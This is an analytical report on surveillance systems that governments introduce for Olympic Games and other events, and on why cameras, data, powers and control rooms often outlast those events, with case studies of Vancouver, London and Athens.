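# Temporary surveillance and AI systems that outlast the events they were introduced for

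## What counts as a temporary deployment and what can outlast it

Governments that host an Olympic Games, a summit or a big football tournament usually add surveillance for the occasion, and they have spent heavily on it since the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Security Governance and Sport Mega-events* (Giulianotti and Klauser, 2010) puts security spending at about $180 million for Sydney in 2000 and $1.5 billion for Athens in 2004. Officials often describe these systems as temporary, and some are removed after the event. Some 900 cameras around the venues of the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver came down under the service contract, and *Privacy and the Vancouver Olympics* (Saunders, 2010) found the removal under way that spring. Athens kept its Olympic cameras, which the police wanted to use on demonstrations. The head of the Greek data protection authority resigned in November 2007 after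 losing the fight over the network's use, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2008).

A temporary deployment is a system or power that a government introduces for a named event or emergency and presents as ending with it. This excludes arrangements that officials present as lasting. *In the Shadow of the Spectacle* (Molnar, 2013) recounts that in 2013 the public security secretary of Rio de Janeiro state was already calling the new joint security arrangements the great legacy of the 2016 Games, so their survival would not break a promise. The definition is harder to apply to emergencies than to events, because a Games ends with a closing ceremony, while somebody has to decide when an epidemic or a terrorist threat is over.

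### The power, the equipment, the data and the organisation

Giulianotti and Klauser use the term "security legacy" for security measures that continue to matter after an event. They list six kinds: technologies, policing practices, laws, the clearing of unwanted groups from an area, changed relations between residents and police, and urban redevelopment. The last three are mostly about the city, and the list omits data, which may be the most durable part of a surveillance system. The legal power, the equipment, the data, and the organisation with its working habits are worth tracking separately.

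The legal power is the authority to use the system. It can last long after its occasion, as Giulianotti and Klauser show with a law that Queensland passed before the 1982 Commonwealth Games. It banned assemblies of more than three people across the state, chiefly to prevent Indigenous protest, and the state did not repeal it in full until 1991. Some systems have no power of their own that could expire. British police use live facial recognition under common law and general statutes, and POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, notes that no primary legislation deals specifically with the technology. (The government proposed a legal framework in November 2026, with little detail as yet, according to the campaign group Liberty in *Facial Recognition*.)

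Equipment means cameras, cabling, servers and software. Whether it outlasts the event depends partly on how the authorities acquired it, because a lease ends by itself, whereas an owner has to find a buyer or a use. Vancouver's venue cameras were leased, but the city bought its 89 street cameras because buying was cheaper, a councillor told The Georgia Straight (*Vancouver police want say in future of Olympic surveillance cameras*). The city planned to sell 75 of them and keep 14 for future "large events".

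Data here means recordings, number-plate records and lists of wanted people. The rules for deleting it vary widely. Vancouver stored its street images for up to 21 days, while the police could keep venue footage of possible offences for their investigations.

The organisation is the control room, its staff, the agreements between agencies and the habits they form. It is the hardest of the four to see from outside because routines can continue without a vote. Vancouver's Olympic security unit was due to disband after the Games, but the city kept a monitoring station in its emergency management building that had also been paid for with Olympic-era money.

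The legal authority for a deployment can end while the equipment stays in place. Vancouver's council had authorised its street cameras on the understanding that they would come down straight after the Games unless it decided otherwise. Molnar, drawing partly on fieldwork by the sociologists Hier and Walby, reports that some stayed up, switched off, after that authority had ended, and that operators turned them on again for later events. This separation is even easier with software. If a parliament lets the authority to analyse camera images expire, the cameras can stay, because a different, older law usually authorises them.

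### Removed, lapsed, retained, expanded

Since the parts separate, each one needs its own verdict. The evidence differs too.

| Outcome | What has happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Staff have taken the equipment down or deleted the data | An inventory or inspection that accounts for every item; for data, a deletion record that covers copies |
| Lapsed | The authority has ended or use has stopped, but the system is still in place | An expiry with no renewal, or a documented halt, plus proof that the equipment or data remain |
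| Retained | The system continues for its original purpose | A renewed authorisation, a maintenance budget or logs of use |
| Expanded | The system continues for more purposes, in more places or on more people | The original purpose in writing, beside a later text or use that goes beyond it |

It is easier to announce that cameras have been removed than to prove it. Vancouver's director of emergency management told Saunders that the city's street cameras had been removed by 2 April 2010. Molnar writes that two cameras on downtown buildings never came down, and that the city kept its Olympic cameras and used them at later events, including the 2011 ice hockey finals. Timing may explain part of the conflict, since cameras removed in April 2010 could have been put back up for the finals. The two on the buildings are harder to reconcile with the director's statement. Molnar's account deserves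 more weight on the city's cameras because it could draw on three more years of events. Molnar also confirms that all 900 venue cameras were removed.

Classifying a system as "lapsed" is always provisional, because a switched-off camera is easy to switch back on. "Expanded" can be easier to establish when legislators put the expansion in writing. For example, the French Sénat (2026) debated an article whose title refers to both prolonging and widening the algorithmic video experiment that France had introduced ahead of the Paris 2024 Games.

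Evidence of what remains after an event often doesn't exist unless somebody asks for it beforehand. A statement on the website of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called on the city, the province and the federal government to hold a full, independent public assessment of the Vancouver measures after the Games. Without such an assessment, outsiders depend on the operator's word or on a researcher who happens to notice what is still in place.

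### How the four technologies work

An ordinary camera network sends live pictures to a control room, where staff watch a wall of screens and can usually call up recordings. The CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from France's national human rights commission, cites an estimate of 90,000 such cameras in the country and a 2019 count of 903 municipal control rooms. It describes general agreement that the cameras produce far more images than people can watch. Most footage therefore matters only when an investigator goes back to it.

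Number-plate readers photograph each passing vehicle and turn the plate into text. The software checks that text against a list of vehicles of interest, such as stolen cars, and alerts officers to any match so that they can stop the car. *National ANPR Service* (2025), the British police's own data protection assessment of their network, explains that the system also records the time and place of every vehicle that passes, whether or not it is wanted, and normally keeps the record for 12 months. At more than 100 million reads a day, that comes to over 36 billion records at any moment. If a reader that a city puts up for one tournament feeds a store like this, it can leave behind a searchable history of people's movements.

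Algorithmic video surveillance is software that analyses camera images in real time and alerts an operator to predefined events, such as an intrusion or a dense crowd, without identifying people. *Algorithmic Olympics* (Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen, 2025) describes it as a layer on top of conventional cameras. Developers train the software on many example images until it can recognise similar events in new ones. When it raises an alert, the operator views the scene and decides whether to send anyone. Its defenders consider it milder than facial recognition because it doesn't need names or a watchlist, and the CNCDH agrees that it intrudes less. But the commission worries that if the training images of worrying situations often show people in hoods, the software may come to associate hoods with risk. The commission thinks such a bias is nearly impossible to find by inspecting the trained model,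 though one can still look for it in the alerts.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, the set of face images that the police have loaded for the operation. According to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the software finds each face in the video and measures features such as the distance between the eyes or the length of the jawline. It turns these measurements into a string of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar each template is to those on the watchlist. POST reports that scores range from 0 to 1 and that some police systems disregard anything below 0.6. If a score is above the threshold, nearby officers receive an alert and decide what to do. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer wanted people, but officers stop more innocent ones.

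*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a factsheet from Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, says that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match the watchlist and that police destroy the watchlist after each operation. If forces follow those rules, little data outlasts a deployment, but the van, the trained team and the habit of using them remain. The factsheet also describes retrospective facial recognition, in which police compare a face from existing footage with stored images of people they have arrested. They make over 25,000 such searches a month on the national database. Police can therefore run face searches on footage from a camera installed for a past event without changing the camera.

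### False positives and precision

A false positive is an alert for something that did not happen, or a match with the wrong person. Precision is the share of all alerts that are correct.

Suppose 60,000 people walk past a live facial recognition camera in a day and the software raises 50 alerts, of which 40 are right and 10 are wrong. Its precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The 10 mistakes divided by everyone who walked past is roughly what people mean by the "false positive rate", and here it is 1 in 6,000, or about 0.017%. If the same software scans 60,000 faces on another day, when only five people on the watchlist trigger a correct alert, it still makes about ten mistakes. The software is no worse and its false positive rate is the same, but two in three alerts are now wrong. Precision has fallen to 5 out of 15 because there were fewer people to find.

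Official documents give both figures, sometimes side by side. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live facial recognition alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. It also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which is the same ten errors as a share of all faces scanned, which must have numbered about 3.3 million. Neither figure counts people on the watchlist whom the software missed. The Home Office factsheet cites laboratory testing in which the system had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist, so it would miss about one in nine.

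With algorithmic video surveillance, the second calculation has no natural denominator because nobody can count all the times a bag was not abandoned. Evaluation therefore relies mostly on precision, the share of alerts that are correct, but this can overstate how useful a system is. Software that correctly reports a dense crowd outside a stadium before kick-off gives the stewards nothing to act on. An operationally relevant alert is a correct alert that the operator also judged useful for security work, and a system can produce many correct alerts of which few are operationally relevant.

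### Sunset clauses, pilots and function creep

Under a sunset clause, a law or power expires on a set date unless the legislature acts. Under a review clause, the power continues unless someone acts on the review. Giulianotti and Klauser mention that the controls on public gatherings for Sydney's 2000 Games came up for review only in 2004. A sunset clause, however, covers only what its drafters include, so one that ends a power but omits the servers and recordings will produce the lapsed system described above.

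A pilot, or trial, is a limited use of a system that is meant to produce evidence for a later decision. Drafters often combine the two devices, and readers then tend to run them together. A bill that the French Assemblée nationale adopted would have let shops run algorithms on their camera images to prevent theft "on an experimental basis" until 31 December 2027. The date is a sunset clause. The word "experimental" promises a pilot, which takes more than a date: someone has to say beforehand what the trial will measure and which results would count against continuing. (The bill has stalled, and in 2026 a joint committee of both chambers threw out an amendment with the same content, as La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports. The group campaigns against the technology.)

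Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond those for which it was introduced. A system can also expand without function creep, as when a city doubles its cameras for the original purpose. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, argues for a narrower definition, under which function creep is a change in what a data-processing system properly does that transforms it imperceptibly and is contestable for that reason. On this account, the phrase is partly an accusation that what looks like more of the same has become different in kind, and that nobody held the debate this change calls for. The narrower definition captures why people object, but it is hard to apply to a documentary record because it is far easier to show from documents that a purpose changed than that nobody noticed.

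In 1995, French legislators drew up a list of purposes for which authorities may film the street. They have since lengthened it to eleven entries, according to the CNCDH. Each addition went through the legislature in public, but the commission finds that street cameras stopped being debated long ago, except by a few human rights organisations.

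## Why keeping a system is easier than removing it

According to the ratchet argument, powers and systems grow in a crisis and do not fully shrink back afterwards. The best-known version is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs's book on the growth of the American federal government. According to a summary on Econlib, an economics website, Higgs traced most of that growth in the twentieth century to the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each crisis the government raised taxes, started programmes and took on new regulatory powers. It gave up much of this afterwards, but never all of it. According to the Independent Institute, the think tank where Higgs is a senior fellow, he also argues in the book that the crises left behind institutions and beliefs that made the government grow faster in ordinary years.

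The legal scholar Oren Gross makes a similar argument about emergency powers in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Legislatures extend time-limited laws and later make some of them permanent, and officials find new uses for them in the meantime. Until the 1973 war, Israeli governments issued emergency regulations sparingly and mainly for security. From 1974 they issued them almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters, partly because ordering people back to work was easier than negotiating with them. Gross adds that a government facing a new threat starts from the powers it had in the last emergency and asks for more, so the older powers look mild by comparison.

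*Spectacular Security*, a 2009 article by the sociologists Philip Boyle and Kevin Haggerty, treats security at sporting events as part of the show, a way for the authorities to look in control of every danger. Their newspaper piece before the Vancouver Games, *Olympic-size questions about surveillance and privacy*, describes the Olympics as a driver of changes that last after the event. Boyle's *Securing the Olympic Games* (2011) gives several reasons why the security measures last: hosts want a return on a large investment, security companies want new markets, and previous hosts and the International Olympic Committee pass on advice. Boyle also notes that authorities often intend the measures to outlast the Games, and may use the event to speed up projects they already had. Those cases fit a ratchet less well, because the authorities already wanted the systems before the event.

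### Money already spent

Events lead governments to buy security that they would not buy for ordinary policing. *Rethinking Security at the Olympics*, by Bernhard and Martin, describes an ice hockey arena in Vancouver. A normal match there draws about 18,650 spectators and is guarded by 11 to 13 police officers, some 20 traffic police and up to 50 private guards, and the matches have been safe. During the Olympics, many security agencies guarded the same size of crowd in the same building, at far higher cost. Bernhard and Martin also compare the C$4.40 that Canada spends on screening an air passenger with C$2,579 per person at the Games, though the Olympic figure looks as if it covers much more than screening. They argue that hosts seek prestige, using security to display their wealth, technology and organisation, but admit that they have no direct evidence of what planners were thinking.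 The motive hardly matters for what happens after the Games, when the equipment has been paid for and the reasons for buying it have ended.

For example, suppose, using invented figures, that a camera system costs 10 million to buy and 1 million a year to run, and brings benefits worth 1.5 million a year in ordinary policing, say through solved thefts and saved officer time. With no event to prepare for, a police force considering the purchase would expect 7.5 million in benefits over five years and 15 million in costs, made up of the 10 million purchase price and 5 million in running costs. It would lose 7.5 million, so it would not buy the system.

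Now suppose the event budget has already paid for the cameras. The 10 million is spent whether or not the force keeps them, so it is what economists call a sunk cost, and the force is right to ignore it. The force only has to compare 1.5 million a year of benefit with 1 million a year of running costs, and it gains 0.5 million a year by keeping the system. The cameras can therefore stay without anyone panicking or misleading the public.

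This calculation leaves out the residents. Putting a price on privacy is crude, but suppose that together they would pay 0.8 million a year to have the cameras removed. Keeping the system then costs the city as a whole a net 0.3 million a year. The force keeps it anyway, because the 0.8 million does not appear in its budget.

| Decision (invented figures, in millions) | Policing benefit | Running cost | Equipment | Privacy loss | Net |
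|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for ordinary policing, over five years | 7.5 | −5 | −10 | not counted | −7.5 |
| Keep after the event, per year, in the agency's accounts | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | not counted | +0.5 |
| Keep after the event, per year, with residents included | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

A lease changes the result. If the authorities had leased the equipment for 2 million a year, keeping the system would lose 1.5 million a year, and the force would send it back. Vancouver's leased and purchased cameras fit this pattern, but they are evidence from only one city. The option to resell has the same effect as a lease. A force that could sell the cameras for 3 million would do better to sell them than to keep them for five years and gain 2.5 million.

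The effect also lasts only as long as the equipment. When the cameras need replacing, the force would have to pay the purchase price again, and on these figures it should decline. If a system outlives its first full set of equipment, the sunk cost can't fully explain why it was kept.

Officials may also keep a system because it was expensive, as Boyle's point about hosts wanting a return on their investment suggests. Economists would consider this an error, but it is a common one. The International Olympic Committee has encouraged this thinking. Molnar describes how the committee adopted the language of "legacy" to promote Olympic infrastructure, during the same period that security grew to roughly 20–50% of all spending on a Games. Taking the cameras down looks like waste when officials have to show a legacy for that much money.

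### Blame, interests and habit

A police chief who removes cameras takes a personal risk. If an attack follows, people will ask about the missing cameras, whether or not they would have helped. If nothing happens, few will thank the chief for saving 1 million a year. Boyle documents this kind of pressure during the event itself, reporting that the Canadian federal police called the Vancouver Games a "no fail" mission and that authorities want to protect their reputation against even a minor breach. It is harder to document whether the same fear prevents removals afterwards, and the argument rests mostly on common sense about incentives. Such fear could keep a system in place even when it costs the agency more than it yields. If the invented cameras yielded only 0.8 million a year in policing, the force would lose 0.2 million a year by keeping them, and a cautious chief might accept that loss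 to avoid being blamed for an attack.

The benefits of keeping a system also go to a few people who know exactly what they would lose. The 1 million that the force pays in running costs goes to a supplier for maintenance and to the operators as wages. The privacy loss of 0.8 million, spread over 800,000 residents, comes to 1 each, and hardly anyone will go to a council meeting over that. Suppliers may have more at stake than a single contract. Boyle describes how they use events to enter new markets and then promote the equipment elsewhere as a "proven" solution. Costs to taxpayers are spread thinly too, much like the privacy loss to residents. openDemocracy's *Shock and awe of mega sports events* recounts that the organising committee of the 2010 World Cup in South Africa was supposed to pay for crowd control inside the stadiums, but it refused to pay the guards acceptable wages and the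 police took over the work.

Officials tend to value a power more once they hold it. Gross describes the emergency regulations that Britain imposed on Palestine in 1945 and Israel kept after independence. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi, tyrannical and immoral. Begin's own government later carried out the most significant reform of the regulations, but said that a state under siege could not give up special measures. Almost all the regulations were still in force when Gross wrote, more than fifty years after independence.

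The public may also get used to a system. Colin Bennett, a political scientist who studies surveillance, says in the University of Victoria's *Mega-events like the Olympics leave behind much more than fond memories* that people adapt to the higher level of security until it becomes the "new normal". Manley and Silk (2014), in *Liquid London*, write that the surveillance introduced for such events inevitably becomes an unquestioned part of the city. But they base this on their reading of the 2012 opening ceremony and the redevelopment around the Olympic Park, which isn't evidence of what Londoners came to think.

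Gross gives a more detailed example, the restriction of suspects' right to silence. The British government introduced it in Northern Ireland in 1988, citing terrorism, and in 1994 Parliament adopted almost the same wording for England and Wales. In both places it applied to every suspect. Gross argues that years of debate had accustomed the British public to the idea, and that people who had accepted the restriction in Northern Ireland could not effectively oppose it at home. But Gross also reports that objections were far more intense in 1994 than in 1988, that the government had a comfortable majority, and that the main opposition party abstained. The majority and the abstention could explain the outcome without habituation. Habituation is plausible, but establishing it would require surveys from before and after, and none of these accounts relies on any.

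### Objections to the ratchet argument

In *Accommodating emergencies*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) object that nobody has explained what would make the ratchet work, allowing powers to rise in an emergency and then preventing them from falling. They also think the theory makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to the powers, who could presumably foresee the ratchet and refuse, or insist on conditions. They attribute the increased power of presidents and prime ministers to long-term changes in technology and population, and point out that individual rights may have grown over the same period. They don't attribute that growth to emergencies either, and they reject the idea of a "libertarian ratchet" too. According to a hostile review in The American Conservative, their later book *Terror in the Balance* holds that checks and balances return in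 full once an emergency is over.

In a 2008 blog post, *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs quotes the sociologist William Graham Sumner's remark that an experiment on a society "enters into the life of the society" and can never be removed. Higgs concedes that scholars still have to explain precisely how this happens.

As the cost illustration shows, the purchase price of equipment matters only when a force is deciding whether to buy it, so the force can sensibly keep a system that it would never have bought. This can happen even if every official is calm and well informed. People who foresee it can help only if they also control the purchase, in which case they can lease the equipment or set money aside for its removal. The same reasoning applies to some new uses. For example, software that costs 0.2 million a year and yields 0.4 million is worth adding to cameras that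 are already installed, though it could never have justified installing them.

Posner and Vermeule were writing about legal powers, which work differently. A statute doesn't have to be bought, but passing it takes political effort, and an expiry date can force legislators to make that effort again. Most theories of temporary legislation rest on this idea. The illustration therefore does little to weaken their argument about constitutional powers.

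It also does not answer the objection that governments would have grown anyway. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen on Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Cowen adds that many Western governments were already growing before 1914. Public spending that rises by 3% a year in peacetime will be 16% higher after five years, so a government that ends a five-year war 16% larger may have grown no more than it would have without the war. Showing a ratchet requires comparing the government's size with what it would probably have been in peacetime. Similarly, if a host city would have bought cameras two years later anyway, the event changed only the date and perhaps the budget. Boyle's observation that hosts use the Games to speed up existing projects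 makes this a serious possibility. Testing it would mean comparing host cities with similar cities that did not host.

Some systems may also stay because they are useful. In the invented example, keeping the cameras is right for the whole city if residents lose less than 0.5 million a year in privacy, even though buying them for ordinary policing would have been a mistake. Vermeule (2008) accepts that governments usually gain authority in emergencies, and sensibly judges that gain by whether it exceeds what rational legislators would give them. By that standard, a system's survival does not prove that anyone made an error. Survival is also weak evidence of value, because the police force in the example keeps the cameras whether residents lose 0.1 million or 0.8 million. Someone outside the force has to estimate both the benefit and the loss.

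### The selection problem

Most knowledge of event security comes from studies of single events, a literature that Aitken (2021) calls "a small cottage industry" in *Seeking invention*. Researchers naturally choose cases with something to see, and the field's vocabulary encourages this. For example, a survey of what Giulianotti and Klauser call "security legacies" excludes, by definition, any system that disappeared.

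The distortion could be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments introduce 100 temporary systems, remove 70 and keep 30. If scholars write about 27 of the systems that stayed and only 7 of those that went, anyone who reads all 34 studies will conclude that governments keep about 80% of such systems, rather than 30%. The cost illustration can't correct this, because it also predicts removal whenever a system yields less in ordinary policing than it costs to run and nobody fears the blame. Finding out how often that happens would take data on real systems.

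Researchers can overlook systems that stayed as well as systems that were removed. Bennett says that databases of personal information have become a lasting legacy of big events, hidden from public scrutiny and shared with other venues. If a city quietly keeps such a database, the literature may describe it as having removed everything. Overlooking systems that stayed makes permanence look rarer than it is, while overlooking those that were removed makes it look more common, and nobody knows which error is larger. To find out, researchers would have to list every system that governments announced as temporary before a set of events and trace each one, including the unremarkable ones. Without such a list, researchers can learn from individual cases how a system came to stay or go, but not how often either happens.

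## Cameras and control rooms that host cities kept: London, Athens and Rio

A camera that a city installs for an event stays in service only if the event budget pays for it, someone buys it instead of renting it, and an organisation that will outlast the event takes it over. Engineers must then connect it to a control room that operates all year, and an ordinary annual budget must cover repairs. New software may later give the camera a use that nobody planned when it was installed. Germany relied largely on mobile cameras for the 2006 football World Cup, and Fussey and Coaffee report in *Olympic Rings of Steel* that what lasted there was a network of security professionals rather than equipment.

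### London before 2012

London had much of its surveillance equipment long before the Games. The Provisional IRA bombed the City, the financial district, in 1992 and 1993. Officials responded with the Ring of Steel, a zone with bollards, barriers, restricted access and cameras, and the police thought the cameras mattered most. In the late 1990s the authorities added number-plate readers and better cameras. Fussey and Coaffee note that much of the expansion came after an IRA ceasefire, when the threat was lower, and attribute it mainly to fear that investors, tenants and insurers would leave. Commercial tenants at Canary Wharf, the newer business district to the east, lobbied for a similar cordon after the IRA bombed Docklands in February 1996.

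The security ring around the City of London has outlived the IRA's campaign by decades. King's College London's *New paper examines how hidden surveillance shapes the City of London* (2025) describes the ring as now depending on less visible technology, including AI and facial recognition. George Legg's paper analyses photographs of the ring taken in 2011, so it is better evidence that the ring survives than of how the police use it. The ring is also an awkward example of a temporary deployment because, although an emergency prompted it, a security zone reassures investors only if they expect it to last.

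Number-plate readers then spread well beyond the City. Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, installed its own to enforce the congestion charge on driving into the centre and, later, the charge on polluting vehicles. Each scheme used the same technology but needed new cameras.

The east London boroughs where most of the Games would take place had meanwhile become a testing ground for surveillance technology. In 1998 Newham began using facial recognition in an area where it had introduced 300 cameras, and critics complained that there was no evidence that it reduced crime. In 2003 Mile End Underground station tested software that compared live pictures with an image of an empty platform to detect abandoned luggage. In 2006 Shoreditch tried cameras with microphones that, according to their makers, could distinguish screams of distress from screams of pleasure.

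The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, also had a suitable control room, which it opened in Lambeth in 2007 for big occasions such as the Notting Hill Carnival, the London Marathon and eventually the Olympics. According to Fussey and Coaffee, the room received pictures from the control centres of 32 boroughs. So five years before the Games, London already had a permanent place to send pictures from any new camera.

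### What London added for the Games

The government set aside £600 million for the additional national cost of securing the Games. A joint letter from the Metropolitan Police and its supervisory authority mentions a further £238 million, which the police could use only if the threat level rose to "critical" or terrorists changed their methods. The security strategy concentrated on defined locations and left most other places to normal policing.

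Much of the technical work for the Games consisted of connecting cameras. *Olympic Safety and Security Programme* (Wilson, 2012) lists the police's camera projects as connections to the new venues, the Olympic Park and more borough cameras, upgrades to the switches at the core of the police camera network, and number-plate readers. Its planning questions include "Its only 60 days – then what?" Wilson, who worked on the programme for the force, labels the extra control-room and radio capacity as temporary, but does not use that word for the camera connections. This is thin evidence of what the police intended. Still, they would have had little reason to remove better switches after the Games, and a borough camera connected for the Games can stay connected at little cost.

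It is hard to say how many cameras London added. The BBC's *CCTV plan to boost 2012 security* gives the largest number, 500,000, from an early police idea to pool the force's 10,000 cameras with traffic cameras and other networks across the city. Most of those cameras already existed. Hot Air's *Britain's Olympics legacy* (2012) cites the campaign group Big Brother Watch for 2,000 new cameras in the Olympic Village and nearly 2,000 more around the city. Panasonic's *London 2012*, a promotional account by a supplier, reports up to 2,500 at the venues. These figures probably overlap, so they can't be added. There doesn't seem to be even a rough figure for number-plate readers.

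Ownership of the security equipment at London's venues was split between the Olympic Delivery Authority, a public body that built the new venues and designed security into them, and the organising committee, which handled routine security at the venues during the Games. An organising committee has no use for cameras once its event is over. Some of the equipment also seems to have been easy to remove, since Panasonic says its installers had eight days to fit out the tennis venue at Wimbledon.

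In the Olympic Park, by contrast, the buyers planned for permanence from the start. Fussey and Coaffee found that the delivery authority's tenders encouraged companies to supply a "security legacy", meaning equipment that would keep serving the park after the Games. Security companies also told them that later public-sector contracts were an additional, and perhaps more compelling, reason to take part.

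### What is documented as staying

The park passed to the London Legacy Development Corporation, a public body, in late 2012. In a reply to a freedom of information request from around 2014, the corporation said it had 88 cameras operating there. Honeywell maintained the cameras, and Cofely monitored them from a control room.

It is unclear how many of the 88 cameras dated from the Games. They were made by Avigilon, Bosch, FLIR and Honeywell. None was a Panasonic, which suggests that any Panasonic cameras in the park had gone by then. But the Panasonic manager who describes the installation was in charge of sites outside the park, so the park may always have had other makes. Even if all 88 were Olympic cameras, they would be less than 5% of the 2,000 that Big Brother Watch counted. This comparison is rough because the corporation's figure excludes the former athletes' village and a neighbouring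 park authority's land.

The person who made the request also asked which security features intended as temporary had remained. The corporation mentioned only a fence around the site, which it had since removed. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *(In)security and the re-ordered Olympic city* describes an £80 million electrified fence, and a writer for E-International Relations found it still standing after the Games. A public park could not operate behind such a fence. The corporation refused to list its other security systems, including any biometric ones, because it thought that disclosure could help criminals. Some cameras may count as retained, but outsiders can't compile a complete list.

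The growth in number-plate readers is better documented, and it had little to do with the Olympics. According to the Mayor of London, the police had about 2,300 in use after they gained access to 1,300 owned by Transport for London. More than half of the network had therefore been bought by another agency to charge drivers. This is function creep in the ordinary sense of the term, but it was hardly imperceptible, since the mayor had promised the change in the 2012 election manifesto and the mayor's policing office held a public consultation on it.

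A later upgrade gave the police more data from the same arrangement. Transport for London renewed its cameras in 2021, and the police had to reconnect them to their own system. The Metropolitan Police's *DPIA relating to the re-integration of TfL data feeds* (2025), a data protection assessment, explains that the new feed includes images as well as plate data. Upgrades like this are easy to miss because the number of cameras need not change.

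### Repairs and new software

Maintenance can be cheap. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime's *Support and Maintenance for MPS ANPR and CCTV* gives a 2016 budget of £230,000 a year for the police's own roadside systems. These included 191 cameras around the government district in Westminster and readers in several boroughs and at two airports. Even if the whole budget went on the 191 cameras, it would be about £1,200 per camera per year. The budget covers repairs and planned maintenance but not the officers who act on the alerts. At this cost, a system needs to be only slightly useful for the police to want to keep it, as in the earlier cost illustration.

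London boroughs have found their cameras more of a burden. In 2017 the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime considered spending £250,000 on a technical study of the boroughs' camera systems, partly to limit its long-term financial risk. A camera network can shrink for lack of funding, without any decision about privacy.

The Olympic Park also shows how new software can change what existing cameras do. In 2021 the corporation tested software from Fyma, a computer vision company, that counted people and vehicles in footage from the park's cameras. Hook, in *Fyma fits AI across London's Olympic Park*, reports that on the route to a shopping centre the software counted over nine million people, 532,000 bicycles, 100,000 e-scooters and 1.6 million buses. The counts were for transport planning, and Fyma said its software never processes faces.

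When later asked about AI on its cameras, the London Legacy Development Corporation replied that the cameras in the trial "did not undertake analytics or have AI with them", and it withheld other details. This reply and the earlier account can both be true, because the analysis can run on a separate computer that receives the video. Asking whether a city has bought "AI cameras" therefore won't establish whether it analyses people's movements. It is better to ask who receives the video and what software they run on it.

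### Forecasts and findings about London

Most of the confident statements about London's security legacy date from before the Games. Fussey and Coaffee expected the programme to "comprehensively intensify and embed the capital's security infrastructure". Rodriguez and Bowe (2012), in *London 2012*, warned that authorities rarely cut back on surveillance after a Games, and thought the government seemed to intend a new intelligence-gathering system for long-term use. These predictions were reasonable given the tenders and the experience of Athens, but they aren't evidence of what happened after the Games.

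Boykoff and Fussey (2014) concluded in *London's shadow legacies* that the Games had left London with "a revamped security state and riled-up activist communities". Their evidence came from government documents, media reports, observation, and interviews with activists and security staff. One of the two had also made the earlier forecast. However, their conclusion concerns the relationship between the security forces and protesters, and doesn't show how many cameras stayed up.

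Later research has mostly not covered the security equipment. In *State of the Legacy*, Bernstock, Brownill and colleagues review ten years of academic writing on the regeneration that London promised. They believe London 2012 has produced more papers than any other Games, but none of the review's five parts, which cover the legacy promise, governance, employment, housing and the new park, is about security. The documents support only the fairly modest claim that London improved the connections between its cameras for the Games, kept a working camera system in the park, and later expanded its number-plate network for other reasons.

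### Facial recognition in 2012

The evidence doesn't support claims that London used facial recognition at the Games. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, quoted one account that described the city in 2012 as "wired up" with facial-recognition cameras, among other things.

The idea probably owes something to the riots of August 2011, when the Metropolitan Police ran photographs of suspects through face-matching software. CBS News' *Scotland Yard using facial recognition tech to nab rioters* carried an Associated Press report in which a person on the Olympic planning committee said the technology was under consideration for the Games. iTnews' *Facial recognition used in riots, Olympic Games* instead said the software was "to be deployed" there. After the riots the police used the technology only retrospectively, and according to a report that Statewatch's *UK* reproduced, it led to only one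 riot arrest.

Wilson's list of police projects for the Games does not include facial recognition. EPIC, an American privacy group, had good reason to mention the technology, but its *London Olympics Underway, Privacy Issues Loom* (2012) names body scanners and identity documents with radio tags, not facial recognition. The psychologist Graham Pike had heard speakers at a 2006 conference promise that computers would recognise faces and follow people across the city by 2012. Two weeks before the opening ceremony, he wrote in *The London Olympics and the science fiction of security* that no such system existed and that security still depended mainly on people watching people.

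The International Paralympic Committee's *Tokyo 2020* (2018) announced that the Tokyo Games would be the first to feature facial recognition, and Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen also treat Tokyo as the first Olympics to use it for security. Tokyo's system checked the identity of athletes, staff and journalists at entrances, which is much narrower than scanning a crowd. Organisers and sponsors like to announce firsts, so their word alone would not prove this one, and an earlier secret trial cannot be ruled out. But the claim that facial recognition was widely used at the London Games seems to rest on plans and speculation. Builders on the Olympic site did go through biometric hand scanners, and people retelling the story could easily have changed "biometric" to "facial". Police began using live facial recognition on London's streets after the Games.

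### Athens: a command system that failed and cameras that stayed

Athens started with far less equipment than London and bought a great deal at once. The centrepiece was C4I, a command system named for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence. It was supposed to show commanders pictures, sound, radio traffic and vehicle positions in one place and help them make decisions. The trade magazine Building described 1,660 cameras, 68 command centres and over 60,000 units of equipment. Before the Games, CBS News' *Big Brother Goes To The Olympics* told visitors that software would watch and listen to them.

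A consortium led by SAIC, an American company, won the contract in March 2003. The Hellenic Communication Service reports that the Greek government bargained the price down to €254.9 million by threatening to reopen talks with a rival consortium. The price covered "a very significant period" after the Games. Greece was therefore paying for later use of the system about 17 months before the athletes arrived.

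The Athens surveillance system was not ready for the 2004 Olympics, although the Games passed off safely. *Security and Surveillance in the Athens 2004 Olympics* (Samatas, 2007) found that the consortium could not put the system into operation on time, and the Hellenic Communication Service also describes technical faults and late delivery. SecurityInfoWatch reported that SAIC denied Greek media claims that only part of the system had been ready, but SAIC had a contract to defend. Samatas, a Greek sociologist, kept following the story for years, and his later book, quoted in Statewatch's *GREECE*, calls the system a fiasco that did not work during the Games or for long afterwards.

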